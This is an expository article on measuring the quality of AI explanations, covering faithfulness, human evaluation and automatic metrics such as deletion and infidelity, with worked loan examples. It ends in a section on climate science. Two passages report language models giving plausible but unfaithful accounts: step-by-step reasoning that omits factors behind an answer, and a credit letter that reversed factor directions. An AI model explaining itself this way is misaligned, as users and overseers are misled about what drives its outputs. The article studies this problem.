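# Measuring the Quality of AI Explanations: General and Domain-Specific Metrics, and Evaluation with People

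## What is being measured when an explanation is evaluated?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways of telling people why a model gave a particular result, or how it works in general. In this field, an explanation is any output meant for that purpose, such as a ranked list of the inputs that mattered, a highlighted image or a paragraph of prose. The field exists because banks, schools and hospitals want to use AI models for decisions that people must be able to understand and dispute, but many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to work out their reasoning from their parameters. In the European Union, the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role.

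Researchers do not agree on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They can check a prediction against what later happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. But they have no correct explanation to check a model's explanation against, because writing one would require already knowing how the model reached its result. So they score explanations in many other ways, some with formulas and some with the help of people, and these methods measure different things.

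### One loan decision, explained three ways

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The model estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk, and they treat an estimate above 25% as a refusal. One applicant, who asked for a 48-month loan and had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account, received an estimate of 70%.

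A feature attribution explains this refusal by giving each input feature a score for its influence on the output. The researchers calculated the scores with SHAP, the most widely used attribution method for data in tables, which averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of features. Among this applicant's three highest-ranked features, loan length and account balance raised the estimate and credit history lowered it. Each score is only a number, such as +0.135, and few loan applicants would know how to use it.

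A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, it might be: "With a loan over 24 months, you would have been approved." (The 24 is invented for illustration.) Counterfactual methods search for a nearby data point that the model classifies the other way. These explanations are appealing because they suggest something the applicant can do, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes how applicants may misread them. An applicant who sets out to raise her account balance assumes that the advice will still hold when she reaches the target and is two years older, but with a complex model it may not.

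The third version is a short letter in plain language, which Van den Bulck and colleagues had a large language model write from the attribution scores and the applicant's details. The letter gives the 70% figure, describes 48 months as "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, lists the account balance as the second factor, and says that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour.

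Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted the explanations in several hundred papers into 14 types by format, including heat maps over images, decision rules, typical examples and text. Counterfactuals are not on the list because they differ in the question they answer, and they still take one of the listed formats. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a rejected loan application as an example of when someone needs a local explanation, and suggest that someone looking for bias may need a global one.

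### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of the three loan explanations could be wrong without the applicant noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that evaluations often treat as one, although an explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

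Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, document a plausible explanation that was not faithful. They built a credit-scoring system on 32,581 applications and computed attributions with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case. They then gave a language model the four strongest factors, with their directions, and instructed it to describe how these change the risk. In one audited case, the language model described three of the four factors as raising the risk, although the attributions showed them lowering it. The text read well, but an applicant who acted on it would have worked on the wrong things.

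This is a single case, and the language model was small (2.7 billion parameters). But Van den Bulck and colleagues also found plausible false statements when they tested five language models, some much larger. Another limitation is that Pratama and Tseng compared the text with the attributions, not with the model itself, so a narrative could match its attributions perfectly and still misdescribe the model. Their two attribution methods agreed on eight of the top ten features but only weakly on their order.

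The same gap appears when language models explain themselves. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer can read like a logical derivation but omit factors that affected the answer. There is no settled way to test for this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

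Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but implausible. Nauta and colleagues point out that a model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, so an accurate explanation of it will look wrong. Suppose a clerical error in the loan records had linked owning a telephone to default. A faithful attribution would rank telephone ownership near the top. A loan officer would probably rate that explanation as poor, even though the bank needs to see it.

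*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problem for heat maps. A map can look sensible because the model and the explanation method are both sound, or because both are flawed and their errors happen to cancel out. It can look odd because either the model or the method is flawed. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of these four cases, when both are sound.

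Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they knew that reasoning, they would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps users perform better at a task does not prove it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

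The imaginary system is also useful, which raises the question of whether an explanation always needs to be faithful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that faithfulness is typically necessary but rarely enough. They allow an exception to the need for faithfulness when a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output. They also note that a perfectly faithful counterfactual is useless if it requires the applicant to change age. Jacovi and Goldberg want to replace the yes-or-no standard with the question of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something.

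### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the scheme that most later work uses. It sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula to estimate quality, without involving people. The result is an automatic metric, a score that a computer can calculate for thousands of explanations. For the refused applicant, a researcher could replace the 48 months with a typical value and see how far the 70% falls. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly for kinds of explanation that studies with people have already validated. It may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often skip the validation and optimise scores that nobody has linked to a practical benefit.

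In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might see two explanations of the same refusal and pick the better one. Such studies cost less than studies with specialists, can draw on more participants, and let the researcher control conditions such as time pressure.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users as they do their real task. Here, those users would be loan officers deciding applications, or lawyers looking for discrimination in past refusals. The measure is success at the task, such as errors caught, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want this compared with a demanding baseline, the help people get from explanations written by humans. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence that an explanation works, but it is the most expensive. And as Speith and Langer (2023) observe in *A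 New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a study that measures only the final outcome may not reveal why an explanation failed.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a paper's evaluation match its claim, so not every paper needs the top level of evaluation. Counting features is enough to test whether a method produces shorter explanations. Testing whether explanations help loan officers requires a study with loan officers, or at least with people doing something close to their job.

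Some researchers, whose arguments Nauta and colleagues collect, would wait longer before involving people in evaluation. They argue that participants favour simple explanations that fit their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the model more closely. They also argue that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of variants, far more than any study with people could test. The first argument is the plausibility problem again, and it seems to count more against asking people for their opinion than against giving them a test with right answers.

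The best-known test of that sort is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. For the loan model, the participant would read an application and predict whether the model approves or refuses it. The correct answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is mistaken about the borrower. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change for the model to decide differently. The letter to the refused applicant states the decision, so a participant who had just read it would answer correctly on that case without understanding the model. A fairer test would remove the decision from the letter or use a different applicant.

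### People or formulas, numbers or words

Automatic and human evaluation differ in whether people take part. This distinction is separate from whether the evidence is quantitative or qualitative.

Evaluations can produce quantitative or qualitative evidence, with or without participants. An automatic metric produces numbers without participants. A researcher who judges that a few heat maps look reasonable has qualitative evidence without participants, which the literature calls anecdotal. Among studies with participants, a forward-simulation study produces a percentage, while an interview study produces transcripts.

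One study with loan officers could collect several kinds of evidence at once:

- test scores, such as the share of the model's decisions they predict correctly
- ratings, such as agreement from 1 to 5 that an explanation has enough detail
- behaviour, such as how often they override the model
- words, from interviews or open questions

What people report about an explanation need not match how well they perform with it. In the experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations significantly improved task scores, although some of the comparisons were not significant. The closing survey found no significant differences in participants' opinions. Researchers using only the survey might have concluded that empty, placebo-like explanations were as good as useful ones, and that neither kind was better than no explanation. Speith and Langer describe a similar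 problem, in which participants report that they understand a system and then answer questions about it incorrectly.

The word "objective" also causes confusion. Speith and Langer use it for evaluation without people, so they don't count a comprehension quiz as objective, though they note that psychologists might well do so. They also sort methods by whether they measure the information in the explanation, the understanding it produces, or the outcome people wanted, such as better decisions. Among the existing methods they sorted, they found none that measured outcomes without people.

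### Twelve properties

People might want qualities in an explanation other than faithfulness and plausibility. Nauta and colleagues condensed the properties that earlier writers had called for into twelve, the "Co-12".

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
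| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | Whether it answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
| | Covariate complexity | Whether its features, and their interactions, are understandable |
| Presentation | Compactness | How short it is |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
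| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| | Coherence | How well it fits prior knowledge and beliefs |
| | Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

Correctness means the same as faithfulness, and coherence means the same as plausibility. Some of the properties conflict. For example, the letter to the refused applicant covers only three features, which makes it compact but incomplete.

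The list also helps to show what researchers have measured. Among papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. A typical coherence test compares the explanation with what it should contain according to domain knowledge. This test produces a number without human participants, but the number measures plausibility, so an automatic score does not necessarily measure faithfulness.

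### How often researchers involve people

Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% used quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Some later papers, including *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024), mistakenly report the 23% as a share of all 312 papers.

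Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainability in the Scopus database, of which 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had evaluated something. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included an actual study with people.

The search terms explain much of the difference. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This search misses papers that use only the phrase "user study" and papers whose abstracts don't mention their study, so 0.7% is a lower bound. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but their search cannot rule out a larger error. Their reading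 of the 128 studies may be more informative. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, many recruited students instead of the intended users, and many measured little more than whether participants said they found the method explainable.

The newest count, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, falls between the two. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Among papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025, 19 to 20% claimed a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 11% is approximate because those 25 checks were spread over 20 questions, which leaves about one for the question on user studies.

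Based on these counts, probably between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at large AI conferences include a study with people, and far fewer include the intended users. The share is higher in human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out of their count.

Evaluation outside the papers looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used explanation methods in a recent project. To check correctness, 44% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 35% had used a quantitative metric and 12% had run a user study. Nearly a quarter had not checked, and 44% said they did not know how to.

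## What do general-purpose metrics compute, and do they agree?

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a metric, or a variant of one, for scoring explanations automatically, without human participants. They sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few of these metrics depend on the type of model or data, so the same formula can score a heat map over an X-ray and a ranking of the features behind a loan decision. Feature attributions have received the most work. Counterfactual explanations have their own metrics, such as the size of the suggested change.

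### Deletion and insertion

The most popular tests of faithfulness remove features and record what happens to the output. If an attribution ranks a feature first, removing that feature should change the output a lot. The deletion test removes features in order, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and averages the outputs along the way. For an input x with d features, where Tₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked ones:

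Deletion = (1 / (d + 1)) · Σₖ f(x without Tₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, d

A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early.

A model that computes 5a + 3b + 2c outputs 10 when all three inputs equal 1. Explanation A ranks the features a, b, c, and explanation B ranks them c, b, a. If we remove features in ranked order by setting each to 0, A's order gives outputs of 10, 5, 2 and 0, with a mean of 4.25, and B's order gives 10, 8, 5 and 0, with a mean of 5.75. A's lower mean is the better score, which seems right, since a has the largest weight.

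Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, so a higher mean is better. A's curve is 0, 5, 8, 10 (mean 5.75) and B's is 0, 2, 5, 10 (mean 4.25). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give A +1.5 and B −1.5.

With images, researchers remove pixels in batches and record the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Papers can differ on whether a high score is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records the probability that the prediction flips, so in that paper a high deletion score is good and a high insertion score is bad.

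### What "absent" means

Most models can't accept an input with missing values, so the tester has to replace a removed feature with something, such as zero or the feature's average in the dataset. Suppose the averages of a, b and c are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Removed features become | Output under A's order | Mean | Output under B's order | Mean | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5, 2, 0 | 4.25 | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 5.75 | A |
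| The dataset average | 10, 9.5, 6.8, 5.8 | 8.025 | 10, 9, 6.3, 5.8 | 7.775 | B |

The model, the input and both explanations are the same in the two rows, yet the result reverses. In this model, removing a feature lowers the output by its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement. Feature a has the largest weight, but its value of 1 is close to the average of 0.9, so removing it lowers the output by only 0.5. Removing b lowers it by 2.7, and removing c lowers it by 1. The best order would now be b, c, a, which neither explanation gives.

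Replacing a feature with zero compares the input with nothing, while replacing it with the average compares it with a typical case. Neither is a mistake, but zero is often a meaningful value. In a loan application, an empty checking account probably counts against the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in images, where a black pixel may be part of the picture rather than missing information.

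Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the results of the deletion test depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. They ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They changed only the replacement, trying noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels, among others. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could pick one that favours a particular method.

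They also proved that the problem exists for models as simple as the weighted sum above. When the deletion test replaces features with zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible score, and for such a model it ranks features by weight times value. If the test adds random noise to the features instead, the best methods rank them by weight alone.

Insertion rankings changed much less in their experiments, but this stability doesn't show that the test is sound. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data. The score therefore favours explanations that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. With most of them,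 the model still confidently predicted some class after the whole image had been replaced. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement computed from the model itself, which improves this trade-off.

Evaluations on tabular data have the same weakness. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) report that scores often change when researchers adjust the test settings. They conclude that a result may reflect the evaluation method more than the explanation.

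### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Explanations of text models often pick out a few words, called a rationale, without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales in 2020. For a rationale R, with f as the probability of the predicted class:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words that mattered should lower the probability the model gives its original prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because if the rationale is enough, keeping only those words should barely lower that probability.

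A good score on sufficiency or comprehensiveness doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. In an invented example, a model gives the review "A superb, wonderful film" a 95% chance of being positive, and the rationale is the word "superb". Given only that word, the model's probability is 94%, so sufficiency is 0.01, which is excellent. With "superb" deleted, the probability is still 93%, so comprehensiveness is 0.02, which is very poor. The model did use "superb", but "wonderful" was enough to support nearly the same prediction without it.

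### Checking the numbers as well as the order

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking. An attribution of 10, 6 and 4 for the weighted sum gets the same deletion score as one of 5, 3 and 2, although its numbers are twice too large. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. It changes the input by an amount I, uses the attribution φ to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

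Infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

If each change sets one feature to 0, the attribution 5, 3, 2 predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The doubled attribution is wrong by 5, 3 and 2, so its infidelity is (25 + 9 + 4) / 3, or about 12.7. A related metric, faithfulness correlation, measures how strongly the predicted and actual falls are correlated. Correlation ignores scale, so both attributions get the maximum score of 1.

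### Overlap with a known correct region

Other metrics compare an attribution with an answer key. This is the largest group that Dembinsky and colleagues identified, with 119 references. The key is often a region or a set of words that people have marked as relevant, so the score measures plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map will highlight the water and get a low score. A map that always highlights the middle of the picture may score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

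Adding the evidence to the data deliberately gives a better ground truth. For their 2023 benchmark *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues painted patches onto photographs, changed the labels of those photographs and trained a model on the result. The model could predict the changed labels only by using the patch, so a faithful attribution has to highlight it. One of their scores is average precision, which is computed by going down the attribution's ranking of pixels and recording, at each patch pixel, the share of pixels so far that belong to the patch. The score is the mean of those shares.

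On one image classifier, three well-known attribution methods scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on the planted patches, and random attributions scored about 0.08. The test is good at detecting meaningless attributions, but it is so easy that it can't separate the real methods from each other. It also requires training a special model, so a bank can use it to learn about an attribution method, but not to check whether the explanation of its own credit model is right.

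### Stability and sparsity

Two applicants whose loans differ by one month should usually get similar explanations. Stability metrics make a small change to the input and measure how much the attribution moves. One version takes the worst case among nearby inputs x′:

Instability = max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Suppose the attribution for the weighted sum is each weight times its value. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 raises its attribution from 5 to 5.5, so the instability, which is the change in attribution divided by the change in input, is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. An attribution that lists only the weights has an instability of 0, but so does a method that returns the same picture for every input. And where the model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too.

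Sparsity metrics reward explanations that concentrate on few features. A common formula turns the attributions into shares and computes their entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the total:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|, and entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Attributions of 5, 3 and 2 have an entropy of about 1.03. Putting all the attribution on one feature gives 0, and three equal scores give the maximum of 1.10.

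*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports that sparsity metrics can produce odd results on images. The formulas treat every pixel separately, so a thin scatter of isolated pixels counts as simpler than one solid patch over a dog's face, even though most people would probably find the patch easier to read. In the study, Expected Gradients ranked near the top for faithfulness and stability but last of 17 methods on all three sparsity metrics for images.

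### How far the scores agree

If several metrics measure the same quality, they should favour the same explanations. Li and colleagues tested this with five faithfulness metrics on image and text models. "Most relevant first" is a deletion test that averages the falls in output instead of the outputs, so high is good. "Area between curves" also removes the features in the opposite order and takes the difference between the two curves. "Consensus" compares an explanation with the average explanation from several models. The other two are infidelity and the planted patch. On one image classifier they obtained these scores:

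| Attribution | Most relevant first (high is good) | Area between curves (high) | Consensus (high) | Infidelity (low) | Planted patch (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | not applicable | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

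Each of the three real methods comes first in at least one column. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps, is barely better than a random ranking of pixels in the first column but the best in the second. This is probably because removing pixels anywhere damages a photograph, so the output falls even when the ranking is random. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels most of this effect.

Across all the models and methods in M4, the correlation between the first two metrics was only 0.29, although one is used to compute the other. The first had almost no correlation with infidelity or consensus. The strongest correlation was between infidelity and consensus, at −0.59 (negative because low infidelity is good), and even that accounts for only about a third of the variation. The models in M4 are small by today's standards, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

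Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. They tested whether different metrics gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. For some methods they usually did, though this included giving a method similarly low ranks. For four others, including the simple technique of covering parts of the image, the ranks were significantly closer than chance in only about 27% of cases. On images, one faithfulness metric ranked this technique second of 17 and another ranked it sixteenth.

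### Why they disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mostly reject the explanation that these metrics disagree because they all measure the same thing imperfectly. If that explanation were right, better engineering should bring the metrics together. They built a four-feature model that outputs 20 for one input and compared three attributions of that output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they used each attribution's two highest-ranked features as the rationale.

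| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion selects a different attribution, even though there is no noise and the researchers know every output the scores require. The first attribution correctly gives how far the output falls when each feature is removed alone, which is what infidelity tests here. But its top two features on their own produce an output of only 1, so they are almost worthless as a rationale.

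Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An attribution can mean that the output depends on certain features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that the output will change by certain amounts. A single attribution may be correct in one of these senses and wrong in another. The constructed example shows only that such conflicts are possible. M4 and the study by Klein and colleagues suggest that they are common, though some of the disagreement in their results may come from unnatural inputs and other flaws in the tests.

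On this view, we choose a metric by asking what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues try this on the letters that American lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Under official guidance, one acceptable method is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. This helps to settle the replacement value, because an "absent" problem is then one that a barely successful applicant would not have.

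Suppose that a short credit history and high card balances together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure related to SHAP, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, would split the 4 equally, giving the history and the balances 2 points each. A letter that gives the top two reasons would then list only the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the balances alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either problem in the letter. If the balances were a clerical error, the applicant wouldn't know from the letter to check them.

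Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, so neither factor would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule lenders should use.

### The case for general metrics

Automatic metrics are popular partly because they can score far more explanations than any study with people could. Klein and colleagues computed 378,000 scores for about 327,000 heat maps. Some metrics take a lot of computation (*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used 1,000 images to test faithfulness but only 100 to test stability), but running them still costs far less than recruiting participants. Automatic metrics also give the same result every time if the settings and random seed are the same, whereas human ratings vary with the task and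 the participants' cultural background.

Shared software makes it easier to compare studies. Quantus is a library of metrics that researchers also use as a reference for checking other code. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) reports that its code for nine metrics reproduces established versions, including those in Quantus. The toolkit in *OpenXAI* (2022) combines six attribution methods with eleven metrics of faithfulness, stability and fairness, which a researcher can run in a few lines of code. Toolkits standardise the calculations but leave many choices to their users. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* still had to choose a replacement colour, and used the dataset average partly because some of the methods it tested use black as their own reference.

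Perhaps the best argument for automatic tests is that they can catch explanations that are unrelated to the model. One test replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the heat map looks the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image classifiers, fails this test. Its heat maps stay largely the same with random parameters, and a person looking at one map at a time couldn't notice this.

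Disagreement between metrics matters little when they are used only to tell real attribution methods from random attributions. In M4, random attributions did worse than the real methods on every metric that could score them, though only slightly on one. Choosing the best of several reasonable methods is much harder to defend, because another metric or replacement value might reverse the result. Klein and colleagues did find that rankings usually carried over between datasets of the same type, such as from one set of images to another, so a comparison can be reproducible across datasets and still depend on the metric.

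Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a clear threshold or benchmark for good quality, which also makes it hard to judge whether a score is good enough. For example, readers need to know that the output started at 10 and that the reversed ranking gets 5.75 to interpret a deletion score of 4.25. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing every score with that of a random or naive explanation, and using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings. Researchers have not agreed on how to combine the results. Li and colleagues average their five metrics after standardising them, but Klein and colleagues warn that averages hide disagreement between metrics, and report its size alongside the average rank.

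Developers can also optimise for the metric. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on the deletion and insertion scores. This is a sensible way to get high scores, but it makes them weak evidence of anything else, especially since much of the insertion score comes from unnatural images. Some older methods have a milder version of this advantage. LIME removes parts of the input and observes the output, and Li and colleagues note that this overlaps with their deletion metrics. LIME also did well on their other metrics, which is more convincing evidence in its favour.

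## Why might different fields need different metrics?

When general metrics disagree about which explanation is best, the right metric to use might depend on the field. A climate scientist looking for physical causes needs a different kind of explanation from a borrower who wants to know why a bank said no, so perhaps the same formula should not be used to score both explanations.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and concludes that "there cannot be an all-purpose definition". Rudin argues that an interpretable model has a restricted form, and that the useful restrictions come from knowledge of the field. They include physical constraints and monotonicity, which in lending could mean that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. Rudin also mentions sparsity, which helps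 with tabular data because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but does not help in every domain. If so, a sparsity metric is informative in some fields and not in others.

This is weaker support for domain-specific metrics than it may seem. Rudin writes about models that people can read directly, and opposes using opaque models with added explanations for high-stakes decisions. The argument would have to be extended to cover metrics for those explanations. Rudin also doesn't define what a domain is, and supports the claim with references and short examples rather than an experiment.

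### What makes up a domain

A field's name covers several things, and each could change which metric is right. Some of the examples here come from Doshi-Velez and Kim.

| Part of a domain | Example | What it could change in a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Pixels have neighbours, while loan applications have named columns | How to remove a feature, and whether counting features makes sense |
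| Users' knowledge | A clinician thinks of autism and ADHD together, as developmental conditions | The units that the metric counts |
| Time available | Seconds at a bedside, or days with a genetic dataset | How many features the metric considers |
| Decision at stake | Refusing one loan, or checking a whole model for bias | Whether the score covers one case or the model |
| Accepted reasons | A tumour is a reason for a diagnosis, but the edge of the scan is not | The reference answer |
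| Legal duties | American lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal | What counts as a pass |

These parts can vary independently. For example, an emergency doctor and a medical researcher both work in medicine, but they have different amounts of time and make different decisions.

### Task factors that fields share

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a few factors may explain most of the differences between fields, and that otherwise unrelated fields may share these factors. For example, preventing medical errors at the bedside and moderating social media both require quick decisions about single cases. A scientist studying a large genetic dataset, by contrast, can spend days on the model's output.

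They propose finding the factors from data. Researchers would build a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the method's measured performance on the task in each cell. An algorithm would then look for a small set of hidden factors that reproduces the matrix, much as a film recommender infers tastes from ratings:

performance of a method on a task ≈ Σ (how much the task needs a factor) × (how well the method provides it), summed over the factors

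Suppose the algorithm finds two factors, which turn out to be speed and detail, and rates short rule lists 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for detail. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the weights for moderation are 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for detail, the predicted performance of rule lists is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, although nobody has tested them on moderation.

Filling in the matrix would take a lot of work, because every cell needs a study in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore offer four candidate factors that researchers could test with less effort on simulated tasks: whether the explanation is local or global, how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and what the designers were unable to specify. As an example of the last factor, one person may be generally curious about how a self-driving car makes decisions, while another wants to check a list of situations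 in which it might leave the road. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) goes further and makes identifying such factors a separate step that guides the design of the explanation algorithm.

If this proposal is right, metrics should depend on the task rather than the field. A letter to a refused applicant and an audit for bias would need different metrics, although both belong to credit, while a doctor and a moderator might share one. But the four factors leave out some of what fields know. We can't work out which part of a lung matters from knowing that a doctor has thirty seconds. A more modest version seems easier to defend, where fields share a formula but each supplies its own reference answers.

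### Three degrees of adaptation

The smallest adaptation keeps the metric and changes its settings. Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, show how much this can matter. They explained networks that recognise small facial movements, which psychologists use to identify pain and emotion. Their score is the share of an explanation's positive relevance that lies in the part of the face where the movement happens:

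μ = positive relevance inside the region / positive relevance in the whole image

Finzel and colleagues compared rectangular regions with polygons that follow the anatomy. On one dataset, with rectangles, lowering the brow had the highest score of eight facial movements (0.579) and raising the upper lip had the second lowest (0.350). With polygons, lowering the brow had the second lowest score (0.118) and raising the upper lip had the highest (0.339). The rectangles included background and irrelevant parts of the face. But the polygons are smaller, and smaller regions capture less relevance by chance. The study did not correct for size, so part of the reordering may reflect which regions shrank most.

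A larger adaptation keeps a set of metrics but changes their weights. A weight of zero removes a metric. Suppose method A scores 0.6 for both faithfulness and stability, while method B scores 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.9 for stability. If faithfulness counts for 70% and stability for 30%, A scores higher overall, by 0.60 to 0.48. If we swap the weights, B scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.60.

The largest adaptation a field can make is to create a new metric for a quality that no existing metric measures. This is also the riskiest adaptation, because there are no earlier results to compare the new metric with and nobody has checked whether it predicts anything useful.

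### Climate science

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) used 40 simulations of the global climate from 1920 to 2080. A neural network predicted the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. Climate scientists use explanations of such predictions to learn which regions carry the signal of warming, so a poorly chosen explanation method could lead to a wrong scientific conclusion. For the year 2068, two methods gave conflicting results in some areas about whether the local temperature counted for or against the predicted decade.

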